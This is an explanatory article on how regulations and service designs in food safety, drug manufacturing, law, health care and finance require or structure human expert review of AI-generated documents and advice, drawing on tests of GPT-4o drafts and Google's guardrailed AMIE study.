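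Validation is more demanding because it requires evidence. The PCQI needs scientific support for the soup's cooling limit, and a chatbot's assurance would hardly count. A PCQI who looks for that support has a good chance of noticing an invented or swapped number. But companies do not have to validate their sanitation controls or their allergen controls, which include labelling. If a chatbot leaves sesame off the label of a tahini sauce, the validation requirement gives the PCQI no further chance to find the error.

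Some mistakes are visible only to someone who knows the plant's history. Gaddam, who writes from experience in supplement manufacturing, points out in *AI in Food Safety and GMP Systems* (GMP stands for good manufacturing practice) that a company may have worded a procedure to address a past failure or a customer's demand. An AI system may not have that information. Suppose the soup company added a second temperature check after its chiller failed overnight. A chatbot asked to shorten the procedure might remove the check as a duplicate. The new version would read better, and an outside reviewer would have little reason to object.

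Gaddam wants qualified people to make the final decisions on hazard analysis, preventive controls and product release. She recommends that companies decide in advance which tasks AI may do, who reviews its output and how they verify its sources. She also warns that AI can give different answers to similar requests, so approving one draft does not show that the next one is safe.

Her proposals are a practitioner's advice, not law, but a company that ignores them takes legal and safety risks. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* that the FDA has already criticised a drug manufacturer, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, for relying on AI without adequate quality control.

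### The Idaho tests

In *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (2024), Janna Verburg-Hamlett, a food specialist at the University of Idaho, tested what a reviewer might find in AI-generated drafts. She gave ChatGPT three tasks that a small food business might give it: analysing the hazards of raw milk as an ingredient, drafting a policy on good manufacturing practices, and writing a cleaning procedure for a Hobart mixer. Some of the results were promising, but others fell well short.

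In the second round, reported in *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2026) moved on to prerequisite programmes. She gave GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, a one- or two-sentence prompt for each of three documents. She asked for a questionnaire, focused on food safety and quality systems, that a food processor could send to a possible supplier. She also asked for a pest management programme and an internal audit policy, both suitable for a food plant under US rules.

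She graded each document section by section. A correct section earned 1 point, a potentially misleading one 0.5 and an incorrect one 0, although in practice she also gave some sections 0.75. She reported the total as a percentage of the maximum.

| Document | Points | Score | Examples of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier questionnaire | 5.75 of 7 | 82.1% | Does not ask whether the product contains allergens or shares a production line with them; does not ask how the supplier's lot codes work |
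| Pest management programme | 7.75 of 9 | 86.1% | Puts bait stations and monitoring blocks indoors; bans all pesticide use during production |
| Internal audit policy | 10.75 of 11 | 97.7% | Could be read as requiring a yearly audit of key areas only |

The audit policy scored high partly because the task was easy. Verburg-Hamlett asked for a general policy, which can be much the same everywhere. She did not ask for an audit checklist because a useful one depends on the plant, and she did not think a chatbot could write it.

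Most of the draft questionnaire's faults were omissions. It asked suppliers whether they had allergen controls, but not which allergens were in the product or elsewhere in the factory. A supplier could truthfully answer "yes" and leave the buyer unaware that the same line also handled peanuts. The questionnaire also asked for a HACCP plan, but a traditional HACCP plan alone may not satisfy the current US rule.

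The most serious error was in the pest programme, which placed bait stations along the building's interior and exterior perimeters and used non-toxic monitoring blocks inside production areas. Verburg-Hamlett called these "critical inaccuracies". By her standard, plants may use only live traps for indoor monitoring and must keep both bait stations and monitoring blocks outside. Bait indoors could contaminate the food with poison. Despite these errors, the programme looked professional, with a table of responsibilities, numbered and tamper-resistant stations, and a yearly analysis of trends.

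This error would be harder to find than the swapped cooling times, which anyone can compare with the Food Code. The federal rule on pests, section 117.35(c), allows pesticides in a plant only under precautions that protect food from contamination, and it does not mention bait stations. The draft listed that section among the regulations it complied with. A reviewer who looked it up would find a real rule about pest control and nothing that plainly contradicted the draft.

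The reviewer has to know how food plants normally control rodents to catch the mistake, especially that a device suitable for the outside of an exterior wall may be unsuitable just inside it. They also need a plan of the building to correct the mistake. Verburg-Hamlett recommends placing devices on either side of exterior doors and every 25 feet (7.6 metres) along exterior walls. She also recommends basing how often they are checked on the plant's risk level, its past pest problems and the season.

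A PCQI might not have this knowledge or ever see the document. Pest control is usually a prerequisite programme, so the rule does not require a PCQI to prepare or review it unless the company has made it a preventive control in the food safety plan. Managers must still assign responsibility to supervisors with suitable training or experience. A pest control contractor would probably notice the indoor bait stations too, but only if the company showed them the draft.

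The error is not visible in the overall score because every section counts equally. Verburg-Hamlett gave 0.5 to the section that contained the indoor bait stations, which could contaminate food. She gave the same score to a section whose only fault was that it put the contractor's name and licence number in the policy itself, so the company would have to revise the policy whenever it changed contractor.

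Even a zero for the section with the bait stations would have lowered the total only to 7.25 out of 9 (80.6%), and a perfect mark would have raised it to 91.7%. The total is a reasonable guide to how much of the draft needs rewriting, but a plant manager cannot judge from it whether the draft is safe to use. The grader would have to report dangerous errors separately for that, and a single one should be enough to fail the document.

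The figures are also weak evidence about current AI systems. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and its newer models are much more capable. A current model might well give the correct locations for bait stations. Verburg-Hamlett graded one response to each prompt and warns that the output may differ between sessions, so her percentages are not reliable error rates even for GPT-4o. She was the only grader and did not grade human-written documents for comparison.

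Her prompts also gave the model no details of a real plant. More specific questions tend to produce better answers, according to a Food in Canada article in which a teacher describes trying ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on food safety tasks with students. In the article's example, a question about the risks in hot dogs becomes one about microbial risks in hot dogs made industrially from a stated list of ingredients. A business that described its building and products might have received a better pest programme, but the people most likely to need a chatbot's help may not know which details matter.

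Verburg-Hamlett concludes that chatbots save time on first drafts and that a knowledgeable, trained professional should validate their output before use. Her tests support the first conclusion better than the second. An expert whose task was to look for errors in GPT-4o's drafts could find them, but the tests didn't measure how many of those errors a plant's own reviewer would find on an ordinary working day.

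### The British proposals

The Science Council, a panel of independent scientific advisers to the UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA), addressed the behaviour of reviewers more directly. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025), draws on a June 2025 workshop with food businesses, regulators, auditors, academics and technology developers. The participants discussed four uses of AI: assessing the safety of manufactured foods, preparing evidence for certification, detecting disease in abattoirs and checking import documents at ports. The report gives the Council's views, not necessarily the agency's. The Council did not ask for immediate changes to the law, because most participants thought existing UK food rules could cover currently known AI systems.

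The Council wants the FSA to publish guidance for food businesses instead. Under its proposals, businesses would name a competent human owner for each safety process. AI could help with analysis but would not replace human judgement at HACCP decision points. System logs would separate AI output from human decisions.

Such a log would fill a gap in the US rule, which does not require a finished plan to show who wrote each part. If a chatbot proposed a six-hour cooling period and the process owner shortened it to four hours, the log would record both figures. If the log showed that the owner had accepted 200 drafts in a row without changes, a manager would have reason to look more closely. Companies also have their own reason to keep a log. The Council says a clear one could support a due diligence defence under the Food Safety Act 1990, in which a business accused of an offence shows that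 it took all reasonable precautions.

The Council also wants the FSA to monitor how businesses use AI over time, including how often people override or challenge it. One workshop participant said that a system should have more than a "challenge button" and should log how often people use it and who they are. This would be useful, but an override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs were wrong. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 hazard analyses and reviewers change 10 of them. If only 10 contained errors, the reviewers may have caught them all, but if 50 did, they caught at most a fifth. A falling rate could mean that the system has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading the drafts.

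Participants expected complacency to be a problem. One said that people get an answer from AI, do not think enough about it, and are lulled into a "false sense of security". In the discussion of manufactured foods, participants worried that staff would assume the output was correct and skip their own checks, which could put errors into safety plans. Auditors feared that neat evidence packs compiled by AI would discourage them from asking questions. In abattoirs, the concern was "automation creep", in which inspectors gradually hand over more judgement to the system and may lose the skills needed to correct it.

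They were also concerned that AI can help badly run businesses produce plans that look very good but that their staff do not understand or follow. Until now, an inspector might have been able to tell from a muddled plan that a company had poor control of its kitchen or factory. If every company can produce a polished plan, inspectors will have to rely more on watching the work and talking to staff.

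These worries come from people who know the industry, but they are not based on measurements. The Council acknowledges that much less is known about how people respond to AI in food safety than about its technical aspects. It recommends behavioural research on how food workers, inspectors and consumers come to trust AI output and when their oversight weakens. It also suggests learning from medicine, where researchers have already run experiments on reviewers. Medical results may not fully apply to food safety, because a doctor usually reviews a decision about one patient, whereas a food safety plan can affect every batch a factory makes for years.

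Participants in the workshop also thought that AI should be compared with the present standard of inspection rather than with perfection, since two auditors can reach different conclusions about the same factory. That comparison requires measuring how well human inspectors do now.

### Advice to home cooks

Inspectors, customers and insurers may ask a business about its food safety arrangements. The PCQI rule does not apply to home kitchens, and someone who asks a chatbot how long leftover soup keeps, or how to preserve green beans in jars, usually gets an answer that no one has reviewed.

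Home canning shows how dangerous wrong advice can be. Green beans are low in acid, with a pH above 4.6, and the spores of the bacterium that causes botulism can survive boiling water. In a sealed jar of beans, the spores can grow and produce a deadly toxin. Safe instructions therefore call for a pressure canner, which heats the jars well above the boiling point of water. If a chatbot recommended a boiling-water bath, which is suitable for most jams, the beans could contain the toxin and still look and smell normal. A company that sells canned beans must follow a separate federal regulation for low-acid canned food, which the eCFR text mentions among its exemptions.

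Some consumer questions are easier to check. In Tom's Guide's *Salmonella and cyclospora outbreaks are spreading*, a journalist asked ChatGPT which recalled foods to avoid and was delighted with the answer, which included sources. Readers can compare such an answer with the official recall notices, but few will if it already seems complete. The journalist's satisfaction is evidence that people will rely on this kind of advice, but it is not evidence that the advice was right.

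US universities have long dealt with the shortage of experts through extension services, which turn research into practical advice for farmers, businesses and households. The Idaho, Penn State and NC State publications on food safety plans come from such services. Extension guidance, like a library of approved answers, works well for canning because a processing time tested for a particular food, jar size and altitude applies in any kitchen.

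ExtensionBot is an attempt to bring that expertise into a chatbot, using material from the extension services. The available test concerns weeds, not food. In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four weed specialists asked several chatbots questions, some simple and others with several steps or deliberate mistakes, and rated each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). ExtensionBot came third with 54% of the possible points, which suggests that a chatbot can have good source material and still give mediocre answers.

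ExtensionBot did best on transparency. It was the only chatbot in the test that consistently linked to its sources, whereas ChatGPT and DeepSeek rarely gave any. For home canning, such a link could matter more than the quality of the chatbot's summary, because the cook could follow the specialist's instructions instead.

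## What do the rules for medicines, health care, law and finance require?

Outside food, the rules differ greatly in what they require of a reviewer. US drug manufacturers must have qualified staff approve any procedure that affects a drug's quality, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. From January 2027, California lawyers must personally verify every citation they file in court, while the state's medical practices need only take reasonable steps so that clinicians can disagree with an AI system. US securities firms must usually approve an advertisement before customers see it, but not a chatbot's reply to a single customer.

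### The Purolea warning letter

In April 2026, the FDA applied its drug manufacturing rules to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, that had used AI agents to write its documents. The owner told inspectors that she used the agents to help the firm comply with FDA rules, according to the agency's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The agents had written drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how staff must make and check each batch.

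The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug of the required quality. The owner replied that she had not known about this requirement because the AI agent never told her.

The FDA called the failure to properly review the documents a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c). It did not object to the use of AI as such. The rule makes a drug manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. It dates from 1978 and does not mention AI, but like the PCQI rule in food, it needed no amendment to cover AI-drafted documents.

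If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised human in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. A competent reviewer could catch a wrong specification. The missing validation would be harder to catch, because the agent could have written every procedure correctly without mentioning validation, and a reviewer would have to know about the requirement already. The owner's signature would not have caught the omission. The FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant, which would do more to fill this gap in knowledge.

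The AI findings have their own heading in the letter but are a small part of it. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant. Purolea released drugs without testing them for microbes, accepted suppliers' test results without establishing that they were reliable, and sold unapproved treatments for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA does not blame AI for any of this, and it gives no example of a mistake in the AI-written documents. These other violations would probably have led to a warning letter anyway, so we can't tell from this case whether the FDA would act against a manufacturer whose only fault was failing to review AI drafts.

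### Lawyers must verify their citations

California's SB 574 is more specific about what the reviewer must check. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, after a series of cases in which lawyers had filed citations invented by AI. It sets no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Lawyers who use it for assistance must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors. The standard is stricter for citations in court papers. A lawyer responsible for submitting a paper must have "personally verified" every citation in it, whether the citation came from an AI system, a colleague or a textbook, so the lawyer can't leave the check to a paralegal or a second AI tool.

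The law does not define "verified". An earlier draft required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). In July the bill's author also agreed to an amendment requiring lawyers to certify that they, or a lawyer they supervised, had read every case cited. The final law contains neither requirement, and the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that the word "read" was removed as the bill was revised.

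Suppose an AI system cites a real case in support of a tenant, but the court in that case ruled for the landlord. A lawyer who looks up the name, volume and page number will find that they match. She may believe that she has verified the citation, although anyone who read the judgment would see that it hurts her client. Her general duty to check the accuracy of AI output probably covers this mistake, but it requires only reasonable steps.

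Even so, this rule is easier to enforce than most review requirements, because the other side's lawyers have the skill and motive to look up the citations. Nobody has a similar reason to search for mistakes in a caterer's cooling procedure.

The penalties come from section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which already governed improper court filings. A judge can order the lawyer to pay a penalty to the court or part of the other side's costs, and the law firm normally shares responsibility. The client can't be fined for the lawyer's unverified citation. A lawyer who withdraws or corrects the filing within 21 days of a formal challenge normally avoids sanctions under this section. That encourages quick correction, but it also makes skipping the check less risky for a lawyer who expects to fix any mistake the other side finds.

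Lawyers must also tell the court if they used generative AI in a document, but the court will not know from this what they did to check the AI's output.

The citation rule refers only to lawyers, so its wording does not cover a tenant who represents himself with a chatbot's help. By filing, he still certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry and that his case is supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. SB 574 is stricter for arbitrators, who decide disputes privately outside the courts. They may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, even if they review the result. The American Arbitration Association, which offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, opposed the bill.

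### Clinicians must remain able to disagree

The governor signed AB 1979, a law on AI in health care, on the same day as SB 574, and both take effect on the same date. AB 1979 covers clinical decision support systems, defined as AI systems whose output aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a medical practice, clinic or hospital must "take reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability" to exercise independent professional judgment when such a system informs a patient's care.

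The bill originally contained a much stronger review requirement. The April version, which the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) summarises, would have required practices to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the system's output and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on it. Legislators replaced these duties with the softer one in the 2 July version, which the Board analysed for its August meeting.

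Suppose a clinic gives a doctor 30 seconds to approve each AI treatment recommendation, and she accepts them all without thinking. The clinic would have broken the April version, because she exercised no judgment. Under the final law, it could reply that she was free to use a working "reject" button. A regulator might answer that nobody can exercise judgment in 30 seconds, so the clinic did not take reasonable steps. But the law sets no minimum review time, so the two sides would have to argue about what was reasonable.

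The softer wording has some merit. The April version would have made a clinic guarantee that a doctor had really thought about a recommendation, which it can't check. A clinic can control her workload, her access to the patient's records and whether she can overrule the software, and a regulator can inspect all three. The law would have been stronger if it had named them.

AB 1979 includes no protection for clinicians who disagree. A separate bill, AB 2575, would have provided some, but the governor vetoed it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes an amended version that barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding a decision support system or for relying on it.

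AB 1979 bars a practice from letting an AI system perform, on its own, a clinical task that the law reserves for licensed people, or direct unlicensed staff in such a task. A clinic therefore can't remove the clinician altogether, though it may be able to keep one who approves everything the system produces. These limits do not apply to documentation and messages that involve no professional judgment, such as appointment reminders.

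### Review can remove the AI label

AB 3030, another California law, gives health care providers an incentive to review AI-generated messages but doesn't require it. Since 1 January 2025, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) has required health facilities and medical practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to include a notice that AI generated the message and instructions for contacting a person. Neither is necessary if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the message, according to the official summary published by Plural Policy (2024).

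The exemption makes sense if the review is good. A doctor who has checked and corrected a message about a blood test vouches for it as she would for one she wrote herself. A notice that AI generated the message might lead the patient to ignore sound advice.

If the review is poor, however, the patient loses both protections. Suppose an AI system tells a patient with kidney disease to take ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys. He might ask a pharmacist first if a notice told him that the message was AI-generated. Without the notice, the message appears to come from his doctor, who spent five seconds on it. The law sets no minimum standard for the review and does not require the practice to record who did it. A practice that wants to avoid the notice therefore has a reason to have someone open each message, but less reason to make sure that they read it carefully.

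### Brokers must approve advertisements

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for US securities brokers. Its *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate qualification, to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A retail communication is written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must keep a copy and record the principal's name and the date of approval. Exceptions to the approval requirement include posts on interactive online forums and material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services.

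The rule applies equally to text written by AI and text written by people. If an AI system drafts a brochure promoting a bond fund to 5,000 customers, a principal must approve it.

The rule fits chatbots less well. FINRA said in May 2024 that a chatbot's messages may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. A reply to one customer would normally be correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. A customer who asks the chatbot whether to move her savings into the bond fund may therefore get an answer that nobody has checked, even though a principal approved every word of the brochure. If the answer recommends an investment, the firm must also meet Regulation Best Interest, a federal standard that governs the quality of the recommendation but does not require a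 principal to see it first.

Dividing communications by audience size made sense when people wrote them all, because a mistake in a broker's letter misled one client, while a mistake in an advertisement could mislead thousands. A chatbot can repeat the same mistake in thousands of separate conversations, each with one person.

In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on 9 July, FINRA proposes to drop the requirement that a principal approve every covered retail communication before use. Firms would instead decide which categories need prior approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the preparer's qualifications, and whether the text recommends an investment. Firms that did not review everything in advance would have to train staff and monitor compliance. FINRA gives the speed and volume of AI-generated communications as one of its reasons.

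The proposal is not yet in force. According to its agenda of 12 October 2026, FINRA was still reviewing comments and expected to file the change with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the second quarter of 2027.

The July notice also contains some of the best available data on how well a mandatory approval system works. Firms must send certain communications to FINRA, whose staff check them against its standards. From 2023 to 2025, the staff found that 24% of the 4,501 communications filed before use and 10% of the 172,898 filed afterwards did not comply. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so principals had apparently approved about 18,000 noncompliant communications in three years.

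These figures are not specific to AI. They cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because FINRA does not report how many noncompliant drafts the principals rejected or corrected. FINRA also does not report how serious the faults were. Of the 1,295 communications that firms filed in their first year of membership, 889 (69%) were noncompliant, even though the rule gave those firms a named, qualified reviewer with the power to reject a draft.

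FINRA does not expect its proposal to cause any material loss of investor protection. Its data can't show whether this is right, because principals had approved all the communications the data cover. Without approval, the failure rate might be about the same or much higher.

FINRA already recommends that firms check AI systems as well as individual documents. It advises them to test generative AI tools regularly and to monitor both prompts and outputs (Plyler, 2025, *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*).

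### Laws against unlicensed AI advice

Some legislators would rather keep AI systems out of licensed work than rely on a reviewer. Illinois did this for therapy with HB 1806, in force since 1 August 2025. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the law's purpose is to ensure that qualified and licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy, and to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems.

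Illinois's ban on AI therapy includes a review rule for treatment plans. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), licensed therapists may not use AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. They also may not use it to generate treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional", which implies that they may use it for plans they review and approve.

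Illinois sensibly sets different rules for conversations and treatment plans. A therapist can read a plan before the client sees it, but approving every sentence of a live conversation would make the chatbot too slow to be useful. Illinois forbids the use of AI where it's impractical for a therapist to review the output before the client sees it.

The ban has a large gap because it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that makes no such claim may be outside the law, even if someone in distress regularly uses it as a therapist. Banning specialised AI therapy could push some people towards general chatbots, which no clinician designed or supervises.

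New York's S7263 bill would cover many more professions and work through lawsuits. It would bar a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give substantive advice that would be illegal from an unlicensed human, in law and other licensed professions (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Proprietors are companies that own, operate or deploy the chatbot. Developers that only license the underlying technology to others are exempt.

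People harmed by the advice could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. The company would also have to tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI, but Mondaq's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* notes that this notice would not protect it from liability. Food safety consultants do not need a professional licence of this kind, so a chatbot's advice on cooling soup would probably not be covered.

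The bill has stalled in the Senate, which sent it back to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). It will lapse when the two-year session closes at the end of 2026 unless both houses pass it first.

Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) supports action against chatbots that pose as lawyers, but argues that New York's bill goes far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends. A chatbot that explains what an eviction notice is would presumably be giving information, while one that tells a tenant which defence to raise may be practising law. Most questions that tenants ask fall between these two, and a cautious company might refuse to answer any of them.

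A ban or a liability rule has an advantage over a review requirement because it does not depend on a reviewer staying attentive. But a ban also withholds AI drafts that a reviewer would have approved, so it helps only if the client can get a professional's advice instead. Utah has taken the opposite approach to Illinois and allowed a trial of AI prescription renewals under a regulatory agreement.

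### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be able to understand the system, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

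A provider could perhaps meet Article 14's requirement on automation bias with an on-screen warning and a page in the manual, though these would probably do little to prevent the bias. The article doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers catch the system's mistakes.

The article also covers less regulated advice than its general wording might suggest, because it applies only to high-risk systems. These come in two groups:

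- AI systems for uses listed in the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, setting prices for life and health insurance, prioritising emergency patients, and helping judges research and apply the law
- AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, which includes many medical devices.

The list therefore covers an AI system that helps a judge interpret a statute, but not one that helps a lawyer write a brief about the same statute or one that drafts HACCP plans. A European soup manufacturer that uses a chatbot to draft its plan must still comply with food law, but it can't rely on Article 14 for help with reviewing the draft.

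Article 14 does not apply yet either. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Until the relevant date, a provider can sell a high-risk system in the EU without meeting the article's requirements.

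### Time, workload and measured detection

The table compares the rules that involve some form of review. It omits New York's bill because the bill would create liability for harmful advice without setting a review procedure.

| Rule and status | Who reviews | When | Standard | Record | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rules, 21 CFR 211 (in force) | Quality unit | Before staff use the document | Accurate and compliant with manufacturing rules | Written procedures; two people sign master production records | Seizure of products, injunction |
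| California SB 574 (from 1 January 2027) | Lawyer responsible for the filing | Before filing | Personal verification of citations; reasonable steps for other AI output | Disclosure of AI use, but no record of the check | Court sanctions, usually avoidable by correction within 21 days |
| California AB 1979 (from 1 January 2027) | Licensed provider | No fixed point | Provider keeps the ability to exercise independent judgment | None specified | Action by licensing boards, sometimes an injunction |
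| California AB 3030 (in force) | Licensed or certified provider | Before sending, if the message is to omit the AI notice | Read and reviewed | None specified | Action by licensing authorities |
| FINRA Rule 2210 (in force, change proposed) | Registered principal | Before use or filing | Fair, balanced and not misleading | Principal's name and date of approval | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Illinois HB 1806 (in force) | Licensed professional | Before using an AI treatment plan | Review and approval | None specified for the review | Up to $10,000 per violation |
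| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | People assigned by the organisation using the system | While the system is in use | Able to understand, override and stop the system | Automatic system logs | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The rules are most precise about who the reviewer is. All of them name a licensed person or a specific role except Article 14, which leaves the choice to the organisation that uses the system. Martin, the salesman who signs food safety procedures, could not hold most of these positions, but a qualified person could do the job the same way he does. None of the rules sets a minimum time per document or a maximum number per day, so a doctor could approve sixty AI-written messages to patients in three hours without breaking any numerical limit.

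The records wouldn't reveal much either. FINRA's record is the most useful for tracing responsibility because it shows which principal approved a communication and on what date. It does not show how long the principal spent on the review or whether they changed anything. The EU's automatic logs could contain more of this information, but the Act mainly requires them to record how the system operates. Its most specific requirements are for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified each match.

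Legislators may have good reasons to avoid fixed minimum review times. A five-minute minimum would waste a doctor's time on a two-line message about a normal blood test and be far too short for a chemotherapy plan. Reviewers could also meet the minimum by leaving the document open while doing something else.

Despite these problems, US regulators have set numerical limits for another kind of repetitive expert checking. Under 42 CFR 493.1274, a person who screens cervical smears by microscope may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, an average of just under five minutes per slide. Within that maximum, a supervisor must set a limit for each screener based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months. To measure performance, the laboratory re-examines at least 10% of the cases that the screener has called negative.

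Smears are more uniform than legal briefs or food safety plans, so a single daily maximum would be hard to apply to AI-written advice. The method of setting the personal limit could be easier to apply. A company would have a second expert recheck a sample of the AI drafts each reviewer had approved, and reduce the workload of anyone who had missed too much.

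## How is expert review built into an AI service?

A company that adds expert review to an AI service must decide which answers an expert will see and whether users must wait for the review. There are four main designs. An expert can review every answer before release, only the answers the software flags, or a sample of answers after release. The company can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates.

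### Review of every answer before release

In the strictest design, the AI system collects the facts of a case, drafts an answer and puts it in a review queue. A reviewer opens the draft next to those facts and approves it, corrects it, rejects it or asks the user for more information. The software releases only what the reviewer has approved. Martin signs every procedure, but his employer doesn't use this design, because the procedures go out at six o'clock whatever he does.

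Full review gives an expert the chance to stop any error recognisable from what is on the screen, even if the AI system gave no sign of doubt. A food microbiologist could catch the swapped cooling times before a caterer used them. Errors still get through if the reviewer overlooks them or if they depend on facts nobody collected, such as the depth of the caterer's soup pots.

### Google's guardrailed AMIE

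AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental Google system that interviews patients by text and works out a diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, that conducts the interview but leaves the advice to a physician, who can review the case later.

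The system first takes a medical history. Once it has enough information, it lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what the patient has told it, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will see the transcript. A separate "guardrail agent" checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. If the patient asks whether a lump is cancer, the system should leave the question to the physician.

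After the interview, another part of the system writes a note in a four-part format that doctors already use. The note covers what the patient reported, any observations or measurements, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. The system also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.

The physician works in a separate interface, the "clinician cockpit", which the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the transcript, the note and the message side by side, so the physician can compare the note with the patient's words. The physician can edit the note and the message before either authorising the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

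To test this design, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario had separate text consultations with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts in the cockpit without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had done the interview. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

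| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct (automated grading) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Reviewer authorised the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
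| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The g-AMIE system did well, but the reviewers' edits improved its list of diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The reviewers improved the human clinicians' lists more often, which fits the earlier argument that a better draft gives a reviewer fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce them. The raters approved of the reviewing physician's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and they most often complained that the physician had not edited the notes appropriately.

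Some edits may have mattered more than these scores reflect. Reviewers often added that a patient needed more urgent or specialised care. In one g-AMIE case that Vedadi and colleagues reproduce, the note did not mention that the patient might need to go into hospital. Adding this could save a life, even if the diagnosis stayed the same.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text, but the consultation times came from an earlier study, so this was not a direct comparison. Reviewing g-AMIE's drafts took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' drafts, probably because its notes were wordier.

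The clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, by text and without giving advice, so the study probably underestimates their abilities, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers did not plant known errors in the drafts, so they could not calculate a simple detection rate. g-AMIE asked about only 64% of the "red flag" symptoms that examiners considered important, although the two human groups did worse, at 40% and 52%. The physician can read every question the system asked in the transcript, but has to notice which ones are missing.

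### Review of flagged cases

A cheaper design sends an expert only the cases that seem risky or uncertain. The AI system drafts every answer, and software checks whether each draft should be held for review. Some checks are fixed rules, such as sending any question about home canning to a specialist. Others use the model's confidence or a second model that screens for problems. Flagged drafts wait for an expert, and the rest go straight to users.

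Fixed rules work well for dangers that someone has anticipated. For Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, for example, the *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposes extra questions for patients taking any of three drugs that prevent blood clots. A patient who reports unusual bruising or a planned operation would go to a physician, regardless of the AI system's confidence level. The rule still depends on the patient answering correctly.

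The main weakness of this design is mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. If it overlooks the tahini in a sauce, its confidence in the allergen statement doesn't drop, so the statement goes out without the sesame warning. The same model may overlook the tahini again when asked to check its work. A rule that compares every cooling time with the Food Code would catch the swapped limits, but someone has to anticipate that mistake and write the rule first.

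A company can make the software flag more cases, but experts will then spend more time on answers that were fine. To find out which problems the software misses, the company must also have experts review some unflagged cases.

### Sampling after release

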